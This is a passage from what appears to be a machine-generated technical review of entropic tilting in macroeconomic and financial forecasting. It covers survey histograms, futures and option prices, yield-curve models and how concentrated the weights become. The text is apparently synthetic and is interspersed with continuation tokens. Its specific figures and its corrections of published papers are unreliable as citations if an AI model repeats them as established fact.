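Bańbura, Brenna and colleagues, in *Combining Bayesian VAR and survey density forecasts*, studied the same European survey and took a much less favourable view of its variances. Their baseline, a pool of 12 BVARs and a one-variable model, was also stronger. They chose the pool's weights each quarter to maximise its past log score. The models differed in size, priors and how much their coefficients could change. They tested forecasts of growth and inflation one and two years ahead, made from 2001 to 2019.

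The survey's point forecasts were good, except for growth two years ahead, but its distributions were too narrow. To check the distributions, Bańbura and colleagues calculated the share of the forecast distribution that lay below each outcome. If a forecaster's distributions are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The survey's shares bunched near 0 and 1, so too many outcomes landed in the tails.

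They then tried several ways of adding the survey to the pool. The table gives the results for growth one year ahead. The last column is the p-value of a test of whether the distributions are reliable, and values below 0.05 are evidence that they are not.

| Forecast | CRPS relative to pool | Log score minus pool's | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of models | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Survey alone | 0.99 | −0.63 | 0.00 |
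| Pool with the survey as another member | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Each model tilted to survey mean, then pooled | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Pool tilted to survey mean | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Each model tilted to mean and variance, then pooled | 0.97 | −0.41 | 0.00 |
| Pool tilted to mean and variance | 0.97 | −0.49 | 0.00 |

Adding the survey's distribution to the pool changed almost nothing, because it received little weight. Tilting to the survey's mean worked better, especially when the researchers tilted each model's forecast before pooling. The order matters because correcting the centre of each forecast changes which models perform well, and so which models receive weight in the pool. When the researchers also imposed the survey's variance, the resulting forecasts closely matched the survey's and, like them, were overconfident.

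For growth two years ahead, tilting each model to the mean before pooling raised the CRPS by 8 percent and slightly lowered the log score. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that this method is the best choice for both variables at both horizons. Ganics and Odendahl also found little benefit for growth over two years.

Some of the survey's poor log score comes from the questionnaire. In early 2009, the lowest range that respondents could choose covered all growth below about −1 percent. Many put a large probability on that range but could not show how deep a contraction they feared, and GDP fell by about 5 percent. The survey's organisers later added ranges down to −6.5 percent. Bańbura and colleagues set a floor of −20 for each log score, but with 73 quarters in the sample, one score at that floor still lowers the average by about 0.25. The size of the penalty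 therefore depends partly on one quarter, although there is evidence of overconfidence beyond that quarter.

The two European studies disagree less about variances than they seem to. Ganics and Odendahl found that most of the improvement came from the survey's mean. For growth over one year, the CRPS was 24 percent below the baseline whether or not they imposed the variance. The variance helped mainly with unemployment and the interest rate, two variables that Bańbura and colleagues did not test. For unemployment seven quarters after the current one, imposing the variance increased the reduction in CRPS from 13 to 17 percent. Ganics and Odendahl did not report log scores, the measure that the survey's variances worsened most in the pool study.

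Bańbura and colleagues report that Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021) found a similar pattern for British growth and inflation. Judgement about the mean tended to improve forecast distributions at short horizons, but survey variances made them worse.

Not every survey is overconfident. Clark and colleagues cite several studies in which the US SPF's histograms overstate uncertainty at short horizons. Krueger and colleagues avoided both problems by estimating the variance from the survey's past errors, which helps explain why adding a variance improved their forecasts. Bańbura and colleagues found that tilting to both the mean and the variance did make the models' forecast distributions more accurate during the pandemic, when those distributions became extremely wide.

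### Do histograms add anything to point forecasts?

A histogram has a centre as well as a shape, so tilting to histograms may improve a forecast through the centre alone. Clark and colleagues separated the two effects by starting from a model that already used the US SPF's point forecasts.

Their model uses the fact that a forecast error is the sum of earlier revisions and a final miss. Suppose respondents predict growth of 3 percent for some quarter, cut this to 2.5 and then 2.2 percent, and growth turns out to be 2 percent. The error of 1 percentage point is the sum of revisions of 0.5 and 0.3 points and a final miss of 0.2. The model estimates how large such revisions tend to be, lets their size vary over time, and uses these estimates to produce a full distribution centred on the survey's point forecasts. Clark and colleagues then tilted this distribution to match the survey's probabilities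 for the next calendar year and, for growth from 2009 on, the two years after that.

For growth from 1992 to 2022, this changed the RMSE by no more than 1 percent at any horizon. The CRPS improved by at most 1 percent, or 2 percent in a sample that ended in 2016, and none of these gains was statistically significant. Inflation forecasts became 1 to 5 percent less accurate, depending on the horizon, sample and measure.

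Tilting to the histograms did make growth forecasts about 5 percent more accurate between 2009 and 2016, seemingly because of the histograms' means. For growth two and three years ahead, these means were lower than the survey's point forecasts, and the recovery turned out to be slow. For inflation, the histograms' means were often higher than the point forecasts until about 2012, while actual inflation tended to be low. Clark and colleagues cite evidence that individual respondents update their probabilities more slowly than their point forecasts. In both cases, tilting replaced one estimate of the mean with another, and which one was more accurate may have been due to chance.

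Clark and colleagues also tested whether the histograms could supply a simple model with information about how uncertainty changes over time. They removed stochastic volatility from their model, which raised its CRPS for growth by 5 to 7 percent at horizons of six quarters or more in the sample to 2016. After tilting to the histograms, the simple model was still 4 to 6 percent worse than the full model. It also fell well short of the full model's accuracy when the researchers tilted it to annual probabilities taken from the full model, so the respondents' forecasts may not be the problem. A few ranges for annual growth apparently contain too little detail to determine the distribution for each quarter.

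Clark and Mertens found large gains with the same survey, in contrast to these weak results. The main difference is the baseline. Their BVAR used no survey information, so the histograms supplied both the centre and the shape of the forecast distribution. Clark and colleagues left out the current-year histograms because they compared so poorly with a model based on the survey's point forecasts, but even these histograms were very useful to a BVAR with no data on the current quarter. Clark and Mertens did not tilt their model to the survey's point forecasts, so their results don't show how much of the gain those forecasts alone would have provided.

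In Clark and Mertens, tilting improved forecasts well beyond the current year. Eight quarters ahead, it cut the RMSE by 12 percent for both unemployment and core inflation and by 9 percent for the Treasury bill rate, but left it unchanged for growth. The survey has no histograms for the Treasury bill rate, so that improvement came entirely through the model's links between variables.

However, the histograms for distant years contributed little to this accuracy. Around the financial crisis, the unemployment histograms for one to three years ahead moved the forecast distribution more than any others in the full set of targets. Yet when Clark and Mertens used only the histograms for the current and next year, the forecasts were almost as accurate. A likely reason is that unemployment is persistent. A model that raises its forecast for next year also raises it for the year after, so the histograms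 for later years mostly match what the tilted model already predicts.

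## What does information from financial markets add?

Market prices change within minutes of a news report, while surveys appear monthly or quarterly. Prices also cover events that few surveys ask about, such as a large fall in the stock market next month. But as targets they have a drawback, because they depend on how much investors dislike a risk as well as on how likely they think it is. The effect of that dislike is probably small for interest rates a few months ahead, but for stocks it is large enough to ruin a forecast.

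### Futures prices and the policy rate

A federal funds futures contract pays out according to the average US policy rate in a particular month, so its price shows roughly what rate traders expect. Robertson and colleagues used these prices to tilt a monthly BVAR with six variables: the policy rate, GDP, consumer prices, the oil price, unemployment and the money supply. In each of the 96 months from January 1992 to December 1999, they tilted the draws so that the mean policy rate in each of the next six months matched the forecast from futures prices, but they did not constrain the variance. The table shows the RMSE after tilting divided by the RMSE before it.

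| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Unemployment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| GDP growth | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

Tilting cut the RMSE for next quarter's policy rate by 61 percent. The futures prices covered at most two quarters ahead, but the policy rate is persistent, so the RMSE was still 23 percent lower at four quarters ahead. Forecasts of the other variables did not improve consistently. Inflation forecasts got worse at every horizon, by up to 11 percent, and unemployment forecasts improved at horizons up to about a year and a half but got worse beyond that.

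Tilting helped mainly because the model reacted slowly to the rate increases of 1994 and 1995. The model treats interest rates as close to a random walk, and falling inflation and slow money growth also held its rate forecasts down. In September 1993 its forecasts matched the futures market, so the half of the draws with the lowest weights still had about 40 percent of the total weight after tilting. A year later that half had less than 10 percent.

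The same episode may explain the poor inflation forecasts. In much of the data since 1960, high policy rates coincided with high inflation, so moving weight to draws with high rates probably raised the inflation forecast too. But in 1994 the Federal Reserve raised rates and inflation stayed low.

Robertson and colleagues got essentially the same accuracy as tilting when they fixed the policy rate at the futures forecast in every draw. For these point forecasts, the improvement came from the futures prices, and tilting was a more convenient calculation than conditional forecasting. Futures prices may include a risk premium, which tilting would copy into the forecast, but any resulting error was evidently small compared with the model's own.

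### From one interest rate to the whole yield curve

The yield curve shows the interest rates a government pays at a given date to borrow for periods from a few months to decades. *Anchoring the Yield Curve Using Survey Expectations* (Altavilla, Giacomini and Ragusa, 2013) tilted forecasts of the US yield curve to match financial analysts' forecasts of a market interest rate, taken from the Blue Chip survey.

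The baseline was the dynamic Nelson–Siegel model, which many central banks use. It describes the whole curve with three numbers that change over time: a level, a slope and a curvature. The yield on a bond with τ months to run is

level + slope × (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) + curvature × [(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) − e^(−λτ)],

with λ set at 0.069. A one-point rise in the level raises every yield by one point. A one-point rise in the slope term raises the three-month yield by 0.90 points but the ten-year yield by only 0.12, and the curvature term mostly moves yields in between. The model forecasts each of the three numbers from its own past value.

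Altavilla and colleagues estimated the model on data starting in 1985 and made forecasts for 2000 to 2012. At most maturities, the model did much worse than a random walk, which predicts that yields will not change. Adding the survey forecasts as an extra predictor did not help. Tilting instead sets the forecast equal to the survey's figure, without estimating from past data how much weight to give the survey.

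The survey covers six maturities, so the researchers had to decide which to use. Let e be the model's error for a given yield and u the survey's, both measured as the outcome minus the forecast. For a normal baseline with variance σ², the tilting parameter is (e − u)/σ², and the expected gain in log score is the average of

(e − u)²/(2σ²) + (e − u)u/σ².

The first term cannot be negative, so tilting helps whenever the average of (e − u)u is zero or more and the two forecasts sometimes differ. In that case, moving the survey forecast part of the way back toward the model's forecast would not improve it. The working paper has this inequality reversed, apparently by mistake. In the earlier normal example with a baseline mean of 0 and a true mean of 1, a target of 3 satisfies the printed condition, but tilting to it lowers the expected log score by 1.5.

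Altavilla and colleagues found that only the survey's forecast of the three-month yield passed their test, so they imposed that one mean and let the model's correlations adjust the other 16 yields. The next table shows the tilted model's RMSE divided by the untilted model's and by the random walk's, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Maturity of bond | Against model, 3 months ahead | Against model, 12 months ahead | Against random walk, 3 months ahead | Against random walk, 12 months ahead |
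|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 year | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| 5 years | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
| 10 years | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

Tilting improved on the model in almost every case. The working paper's reported gain of "up to 52%" is a reduction in squared error for the three-month yield, equivalent to a 31 percent cut in RMSE. The random walk, which forecasts no change, was harder to beat. The tilted forecasts were significantly more accurate than it only for maturities up to 15 months at the three-month horizon, and for the six- and nine-month maturities at the six-month horizon. For the five-year yield a year ahead, the random walk was much more accurate. The abstract of the journal version, Altavilla, Giacomini and Ragusa (2017), omits the 52 percent figure but still reports large and significant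 gains over the standard models.

The survey added information because analysts reacted faster than the model to the Federal Reserve's announcement on August 9, 2011, that it expected to keep its policy rate exceptionally low at least through mid-2013. Before the announcement, both the model and the analysts predicted that short-term rates would rise over the following year. The analysts revised their forecasts at once, while the model kept predicting an increase for several months. Tilting moved the whole predicted curve down toward the actual one. Across the sample, the part of the tilted forecasts that the model's three numbers could not explain was also related to such announcements and to measures of real economic activity.

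### Why option prices are not forecasts

Options seem well suited to tilting because their prices provide a whole distribution. A put option pays out if a share price or index falls below a set level, the strike price, and a call option pays out if it rises above the strike price. By comparing options with many strike prices, an economist can work out what investors pay today for a dollar they will receive only if the index ends up in a given range. Scaling these prices so that they add up to one across all ranges gives the risk-neutral distribution.

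Suppose a stock index is at 100, cash earns no interest, and in a year the index will be at either 110 or 85. The only risk-neutral probabilities consistent with today's price are 60 percent for 110 and 40 percent for 85, because these make the average 100. A put with a strike price of 100 pays 15 if the index falls to 85, so it costs 40 percent of 15, or 6. The put costs 6 whatever the actual probabilities are, because at any other price traders could combine it with the index and cash to make a riskless profit.

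Investors who dislike risk will hold stocks only if they expect to earn more than on cash, so they must think the good outcome is more than 60 percent likely. Working out how much more requires an assumption about their attitude to risk. Lewis (2019), in *Option-based Equity Risk Premiums*, estimates the investors' probabilities by tilting. He multiplies the risk-neutral density of each outcome by exp(κx), where x is the logarithm of the return and κ measures investors' risk aversion, and rescales the result. He estimates from past US returns that κ is 3, give or take 0.5. The table applies this method to the example.

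| | Risk-neutral | Real-world, with κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the index rises to 110 | 60% | 76% |
| Average return | 0% | 4.1% |
| Standard deviation of return | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Average payoff of the put | 6.00 | 3.53 |

A forecaster who copied the risk-neutral mean would predict that stocks earn no more than cash. Copying the variance would be a smaller mistake. The correction is uncertain, since values of κ between 2.5 and 3.5 give average returns between 3.5 and 4.7 percent. In ordinary tilting, a forecaster with a nowcast starts with the mean, but Lewis starts with the tilting parameter and calculates the mean from it.

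The risk-neutral distribution of stock returns has a long lower tail, which reflects how much investors pay for protection against crashes. Tilting the distribution away from that tail narrows it, so the real-world variance is lower than the risk-neutral variance. Arvanitis and colleagues approximate this effect in their simulations. With their settings, including a risk aversion of 5, option prices that imply an annual volatility of 20 percent are consistent with an actual volatility of about 17.6 percent.

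Stutzer's option pricing method, described earlier, converts actual probabilities into risk-neutral ones. In the example, it would turn the 76 percent back into 60 percent and value the put correctly at 6. The resulting distribution is suitable for pricing an option but not for predicting whether it will pay out.

### Using option prices in stock return forecasts

The equity premium is the return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset. Average returns are very hard to predict, but volatility is more predictable, and option prices reflect recent news about it. This suggests taking the spread of a forecast from the options market and its centre from another source.

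*Option-Implied Equity Premium Predictions via Entropic Tilting* (Metaxoglou, Pettenuzzo and Smith, 2019) combined the two in this way. Its baselines were stochastic volatility and GARCH models. Both estimate the current variance from the size of recent surprises, so they reflect a change in risk only after returns have become more volatile. The researchers tilted the forecast distributions using the second moment of the risk-neutral distribution, and required the expected equity premium to be zero or more. For US forecasts from January 1990 to December 2014, tilting improved both statistical accuracy and value to an investor.

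A second moment is an average squared value, and constraining it can move the mean as well as the spread. Suppose a model's forecast of next month's equity premium is normal with a mean of 0.5 percent and a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster tilts it so that the average squared return rises to 36. The standard deviation rises to about 5.9, and the mean more than doubles, to 1.09 percent. With a normal baseline, this constraint does not change the ratio of the mean to the variance. In the simplest theory of portfolio choice, an investor's holding of stocks is proportional to that ratio, so the holding would stay the same despite the higher risk. If the forecaster also fixes the mean at 0.5 percent, the investor cuts the holding by more than half.

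When the baseline mean is −0.2 percent, the same constraint on squared returns would push it down to −0.45 percent. The bound on the premium prevents this and sets the mean at zero.

The argument for the bound is that risk-averse investors have little reason to hold stocks if they expect to earn less than on a safe asset. *Forecasting Stock Returns under Economic Constraints* (Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov, 2013) tested the bound without information from options. It compared the squared errors of regressions on standard predictors, such as the dividend yield, with those of a simple forecast equal to the average past premium. Without the bound, the regressions' squared errors were on average 0.53 percent larger for monthly returns and 5.27 percent larger for annual returns. With the bound, they were 0.19 and 3.10 percent smaller.

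Even small improvements in predicting returns can be useful to an investor. Pettenuzzo and colleagues measured their value with the certainty equivalent return, which is the safe return an investor would find as attractive as a risky portfolio. For an investor with a risk aversion of 5, the bound raised this return by about half a percentage point a year. With an upper limit on the ratio of the premium to its volatility as well, the gain was about one point.

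These gains do not carry over directly to tilting, because Pettenuzzo and colleagues imposed the bound when they estimated the model. The predicted premium had to be nonnegative at every past date, which ruled out many coefficient values and improved forecasts even in months when the bound had no direct effect. Tilting applies the bound only to the current forecast, so it gives the same point forecast as replacing negative predictions with zero, a method John Campbell and Samuel Thompson proposed in 2008. In an example with the dividend yield, Pettenuzzo and colleagues found that this simpler method had long spells of poor accuracy, notably in the mid-1990s.

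### A recent test with trading costs

Arvanitis and colleagues (2025) avoided the choice between copying the risk-neutral distribution and assuming a value for investors' risk aversion. They forecast the one-month return on the S&P 500 index in 321 months from 1996 to January 2023. For each option on the index, they required

bid price ≤ average of (m × payoff) ≤ ask price,

where the bid is what a seller receives, the ask is what a buyer pays, and m is the value today of an extra dollar for each level of the index in a month's time. Investors value a dollar more after a crash, so m must fall as the index rises. The researchers imposed this and another mild condition on the shape of m, and then chose m and the tilted distribution together so that the relative entropy was as small as possible. For comparison, they repeated the exercise with m constant, which gives a risk-neutral distribution.

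They used three baselines: a lognormal distribution, a rescaled history of past returns, and simulations from a GARCH model. The table gives test statistics for the improvement in log score over the untilted baseline. Values above 1.64 are significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test.

| Baseline | Tilted, with m estimated | Tilted, with m constant |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 5.06 | 3.68 |
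| Past returns | 3.27 | 2.32 |
| GARCH | 1.82 | 1.67 |

Tilting helped most with the worst baseline, the lognormal distribution, which lacks the long lower tail that option prices supplied. But the tilted lognormal forecast was still no better than the untilted GARCH forecast, so in this case using a better model helped about as much as adding the options data. The evidence for the GARCH baseline is also fragile, because its test statistic falls to about 1.5 when the sample leaves out recessions or the months with the highest expected volatility.

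Arvanitis and colleagues then asked whether an investor could profit from the better forecasts. Each month the investor held the index and could buy a put to insure against a fall, sell a call, which gives up some of the gains from a rise, or do both. The investor bought at the ask price and sold at the bid price. In a typical month, the gap averaged about 13 percent of the price for puts and 15 percent for calls. The next table gives the certainty equivalent return in percent a year for an investor with a risk aversion of 1. Holding the index alone gave 6.24.

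| Baseline | Untilted | Tilted, with m estimated | Tilted, with m constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 4.73 | 5.61 | 1.11 |
| Past returns | 6.05 | 6.28 | 2.26 |
| GARCH | 6.51 | 6.46 | 2.77 |

Arvanitis and colleagues' figures do not support their statement that the tilted forecasts beat the index and improved on all three baselines. The tilted lognormal forecast did worse than the index, and the tilted GARCH forecast did slightly worse than the untilted one. For a more cautious investor with a risk aversion of 4, tilting the GARCH forecast lowered the return from 2.36 to 1.72 percent. Where tilting helped, much of the benefit probably came from trading less. With the lognormal baseline, for example, the investor bought puts in 11 percent of months without tilting and in 1 percent with it.

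The last column shows the cost of mistaking risk-neutral probabilities for real ones. In the two-outcome example, someone who believes the 40 percent chance of a fall expects a put that costs 6 to pay 6 on average, so the insurance seems free. The put actually pays 3.53 on average. The investor who relied on the risk-neutral forecasts bought a put in at least 90 percent of months and lost most of the return on stocks to the cost of insurance, which buying at the ask price increased. Yet the same forecasts had better log scores than the untilted baselines. A forecast can therefore have a better log score and still lead to expensive decisions if its errors are in the part of the distribution that those decisions depend on.

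Trading costs also limit how much a forecaster can learn from options, because a wide gap between bid and ask prices constrains the forecast only loosely. In a simulation with a biased and imprecise baseline, the median relative entropy between the forecast and the truth was 0.040. Tilting to five options with a gap of 1 percent reduced it to 0.032, and tilting to 25 options with a gap of 0.2 percent reduced it to 0.017. When the baseline was already accurate, tilting did not improve it.

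### Investors' own views

Portfolio managers often have views that they can't get from market prices, such as a belief that stocks will do less well than usual relative to bonds. In 2008 Attilio Meucci proposed a way of adding such views to a risk model and called it entropy pooling. It is entropic tilting under another name, with simulated market outcomes as the draws and the manager's views as the constraints. A view can also be a ranking. For example, "stocks will return at least as much as bonds" requires the average stock return minus the average bond return to be at least zero.

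Suppose a model's forecasts of annual returns are normal and independent, with a mean of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 16 for stocks, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5 for bonds. A manager expects stocks to beat bonds by 1 point instead of the model's 4. Tilting to this view lowers the mean for stocks to 3.27 percent and raises the mean for bonds to 2.27. The mean for stocks moves more because their forecast is much more uncertain.

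Meucci added a step for managers who are not fully confident in their views: averaging the tilted and baseline probabilities. With 50 percent confidence, the means in the example are 4.63 percent for stocks and 2.13 percent for bonds, a gap of 2.5 points. Tilting directly to that gap would give the same means but a slightly narrower distribution, because averaging includes the uncertainty from the difference between the manager's view and the model's forecast. A forecaster could do the same with a nowcast or market price they only partly trust, but would still have to decide how much confidence to place in it.

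## When does the reweighting break down?

Tilting can only reweight draws that the model has already produced. When the target is close to the baseline, the weight is spread over thousands of draws, and the tilted forecast is nearly as precise as the original. A distant target puts most of the weight on a few unusual draws, so everything else in the forecast, such as next year's unemployment, depends on the values those draws happen to contain.

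### Measuring how unequal the weights are

The most common measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals N, the number of draws, if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For the five draws at 0 to 4 percent growth, it is 4.4 after tilting the mean to 2.5 percent and 2.0 after tilting it to 3.5 percent.

Robertson and colleagues also report relative numerical efficiency (RNE), a measure they took from the econometrician John Geweke. It applies to one forecast quantity at a time. If h is that quantity and h̄ is its tilted mean, then

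RNE = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − h̄)² / [N Σ wᵢ²(hᵢ − h̄)²].

The relative numerical efficiency (RNE) is 1 when the weights are equal, and N × RNE is the effective number of draws for the quantity h, where N is the actual number of draws. The same weights can give a different RNE for each quantity. When Robertson and colleagues imposed their asset-pricing condition eight quarters ahead, the average RNE was 0.05 for the eighth quarter and 0.19 for the first.

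A Lorenz curve, which economists normally use for incomes, shows how the total weight is distributed across the draws. The forecaster sorts the draws from the smallest weight to the largest and plots the share of the total weight held by the lowest 10 percent, the lowest 20 percent, and so on. Equal weights give a straight diagonal line. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and that line, so it is 0 for equal weights and close to 1 if one draw has almost all the weight.

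### The Gaussian rule

For a normal baseline, a short calculation gives the effective share of the draws. Let y be the outcome in standard deviations from the baseline mean. Shifting the mean by d standard deviations takes a tilting parameter of d, so each draw's weight is proportional to exp(dy). For a standard normal y, the average of exp(ay) is exp(a²/2). The average weight is therefore exp(d²/2), and the average squared weight is exp(2d²). The effective share is the square of the first divided by the second:

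ESS/N = exp(d²) / exp(2d²) = exp(−d²).

On the Lorenz curve of the weights, the fraction p of draws with the smallest weights has a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d) of the total weight, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Shift in mean (standard deviations) | Effective share | Effective draws out of 5,000 | Weight on the lower half of draws | Weight on the top 0.2% of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
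| 0.5 | 78% | 3,894 | 31% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 1,839 | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 92 | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.6 | 0.1% | 55% |

When the mean is shifted by three standard deviations, the rule gives an effective sample size (ESS) below 1 for 5,000 draws. The ESS computed from actual weights cannot fall below 1. In a typical sample of 5,000 normal draws, about seven lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, and weights that raise the average to that level have an ESS of roughly ten. The computed ESS is therefore too optimistic for shifts this large.

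Shifting the mean by d standard deviations gives a relative entropy, K, of d²/2, so the effective share of the draws, exp(−d²), can also be written as exp(−2K). This second form also applies to constraints on the means of several jointly normal variables. Nowcasts of four uncorrelated variables, each one standard deviation from the model's forecast, leave 1.8 percent of the draws effective, the same share as a single nowcast two standard deviations away.

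The rule roughly matches two of the three applications by Robertson and colleagues. The figures are averages over their forecast dates.

| | Futures prices | Taylor rule | Asset-pricing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Effective share by the rule | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| RNE, range across horizons | 0.75–0.79 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.05–0.19 |
| Largest weight, as a multiple of an equal weight | 7 | 24 | 120 |
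| Gini coefficient | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The rule is much too generous for the asset-pricing condition, so a forecaster should use it to judge a target in advance and then check the actual weights.

Changing the variance matters as well. If v is the target variance divided by the baseline variance, the effective share for a normal baseline becomes

√(v(2 − v)) × exp(−d²/(2 − v)).

Shifting the mean by two standard deviations while halving the standard deviation leaves 6.7 percent of the draws effective, compared with 1.8 percent for the shift alone. The extra constraint raises the relative entropy, but the narrower forecast gives little weight to draws far beyond the target. Widening the forecast is harder, because the effective share falls to zero as the variance approaches twice its original value, even if the mean stays the same. The earlier stock-return example, in which a constraint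 on squared returns raised the standard deviation from 4 to 5.9, is past this limit. Its weighted averages still converge as the number of draws grows, but slowly, because rare draws with very large weights keep changing them.

For quantile constraints, the effective share of draws is 1/Σ(sᵢ²/s₀ᵢ), where s₀ᵢ is the baseline probability of range i and sᵢ is the target probability. Raising the chance of a contraction from 10 to 25 percent leaves 80 percent of the draws effective. Tallman and West tried quartile constraints on the sum of two positively related quantities. Raising the three quartiles by 5, 15 and 20 percent left about 70 percent of the draws effective, while raising them by 15, 25 and 50 percent left about 17 percent. With negatively related quantities, the milder targets left 53 percent. Such quantities partly offset each other, so their sum varies less and the same percentage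 increase takes it further into the tail.

### Ten draws with most of the weight

The joint tilt by Krueger and colleagues for the last quarter of 2008 is an extreme case, with ten of the 5,000 draws holding 55 percent of the weight. With that much weight on ten draws, the ESS can be no higher than 32. Shifting a normal forecast by nearly three standard deviations would concentrate the weights about as much. The weights for inflation alone were far more even, but the quarter of draws with the smallest weights still held only about 7 percent of the total.

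Krueger and colleagues found this reliance on a few draws striking but not harmful to accuracy. They also tried simulating extra draws in the tails of the BVAR's distribution, which made the weights much more balanced but did not improve the CRPS.

A rough calculation suggests why. With 32 effective draws, simulation noise gives a mean forecast a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations. Because the variances of independent errors add, this noise would raise the RMSE of a well-calibrated forecast by only about 1.5 percent. Most quarters in the sample needed a much smaller tilt, so their forecasts would be less noisy. The noise matters more to someone who has to use the one forecast with 32 effective draws. An estimated probability of 20 percent would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so running the simulation again could give 13 or 27 percent.

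Tail probabilities can be unreliable even when the ESS seems adequate. Suppose a forecaster has 5,000 draws from a normal forecast and lowers its mean by one standard deviation, which reduces the ESS to 1,839. The probability of an outcome at least three standard deviations below the old mean is then 2.3 percent, but the estimate of it relies on only about seven draws that low.

The number of draws needed depends on what the forecaster wants to calculate. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), averages of bounded quantities are sure to be accurate if the number of draws is much larger than the average squared ratio of new to old weights, which means an ESS far above 1. This condition can require more draws than necessary. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about exp(K) draws are both necessary and sufficient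 in many large problems. For a shift of three standard deviations, exp(K) is 90, while the average squared ratio is about 8,100. But their result has a margin that depends on how much the log weights vary, and with a single variable this margin is a factor of about 20 either way. They also show that estimating a rare event's probability accurately takes many more draws, about 780 in the example with seven tail draws. And they warn against judging accuracy by the variance of the simulated weights, since the draws that would reveal a problem may be missing from the sample.

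### Targets that no weights can meet

A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values. If the highest growth rate in any draw is 4 percent, no weights can produce a mean of 4.5. In 5,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a target beyond that has no solution. The function M, which the computer minimises to find the tilting parameter, then has no minimum and keeps falling toward zero as the parameter rises. The search either fails or stops with nearly all the weight on one draw.

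With several constraints, each target can lie within the range of its variable's draws and still be incompatible with the others. Suppose three draws have growth of 0, 2 and 4 percent with unemployment of 6, 5 and 4 percent. If mean growth is 2 percent, mean unemployment must be 5 percent, so a target of 5.5 has no solution. A variance target can also be impossible to meet. With draws at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent, any weights that give a mean of 2.5 give a variance of at least 0.25.

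Tilting can badly distort a forecast even when a solution still exists. *A robust approach to tilting* (Montes-Galdón, Paredes and Wolf, 2026) gives an example from the first quarter of 2020, using forecasts of euro-area growth a year ahead. Respondents to the European Central Bank's survey already expected GDP to fall by 2.8 percent, with a variance of about 15.3, while a pool of BVARs had no data on the pandemic and still predicted growth. The two distributions barely overlapped, and in such cases tilting can produce a forecast that has two peaks or rests on very few draws. GDP fell by about 5 percent, so it would have been a mistake to discard the survey forecast because it fitted the model poorly.

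### When only the simulation has a solution

Very fat tails can leave a mean constraint with no solution, a problem that is harder to notice. This happens when the baseline average of exp(γy), called the moment generating function, is infinite for every γ that would move the mean in the required direction.

*Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures* (Dey and Juneja, 2012) uses the Pareto distribution, a common model for large losses, to show that a baseline can have no closest distribution with the target mean. For example, the density 3/(1 + x)⁴ for x ≥ 0 has a mean of 0.5. Moving 0.33 percent of the probability to outcomes above 100 raises the mean to 1, with a relative entropy of 0.024. Moving only 0.0033 percent to outcomes above 10,000 gives the same mean, with a relative entropy of 0.0005. Moving less probability further out can always reach the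 target with a lower relative entropy, so there is no minimum.

Simulation hides the problem because any finite set of draws still gives a solution for a target within its range. But as the number of draws grows, the computed tilting parameter drifts toward zero, and the extra 0.5 in the mean depends increasingly on a few enormous draws. Analysts can check for this by rerunning the simulation with several times as many draws and seeing whether the tilting parameter stabilizes.

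The BVAR of Krueger and colleagues has tails of this kind. In their model, the log of each shock's variance λ follows a random walk with normal steps. Given λ, a shock is normal, and the average of exp(γ × shock) is exp(γ²λ/2). The forecaster then averages this over λ, which is lognormal. The density of log λ falls like exp(−(log λ)²/2φ), where φ is the variance of a step, but exp(γ²λ/2) eventually rises much faster, so the overall average is infinite for every γ except zero. Strictly speaking, a constraint on the mean alone therefore has no solution in this model unless the target is the model's own mean.

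How much this matters in practice depends on how quickly volatility changes. Suppose the shock variance is typically 4 and the tilting parameter is −0.4, close to the value for growth in 2008. If log λ has a standard deviation of 0.22, larger values contribute less and less to the average until 26 standard deviations above the centre, which no simulation will reach. Beyond that point, their contributions rise again. If the standard deviation is 1, the rise starts at 1.6 standard deviations, a point that about 5 percent of draws exceed. If log λ follows a random walk with steps of 0.22 a quarter, its standard deviation takes 20 quarters to reach 1. At this pace, a mean constraint on the current quarter is safe in practice, but one several years ahead may not be.

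Narrowing the variance removes the difficulty. With both constraints, the 2008 weights for growth are bell-shaped and have a maximum, so their average is finite however fat the tails are. The weights from quantile constraints also have a maximum, so their average is finite too.

Dey and Juneja propose replacing relative entropy with a measure they call polynomial divergence, which includes the method of squared weights. In the Pareto example, squared weights multiply the density by (2/3)(1 + x). The result is 2/(1 + x)³, another Pareto distribution, with a mean of exactly 1 and 75 percent of the draws effective. But squared weights can create an unwanted link between unrelated quantities, and Dey and Juneja note that a solution can fail to exist under their measure too. If the constraints are on the probabilities of separate ranges, both measures give the same answer.

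### Remedies and their costs

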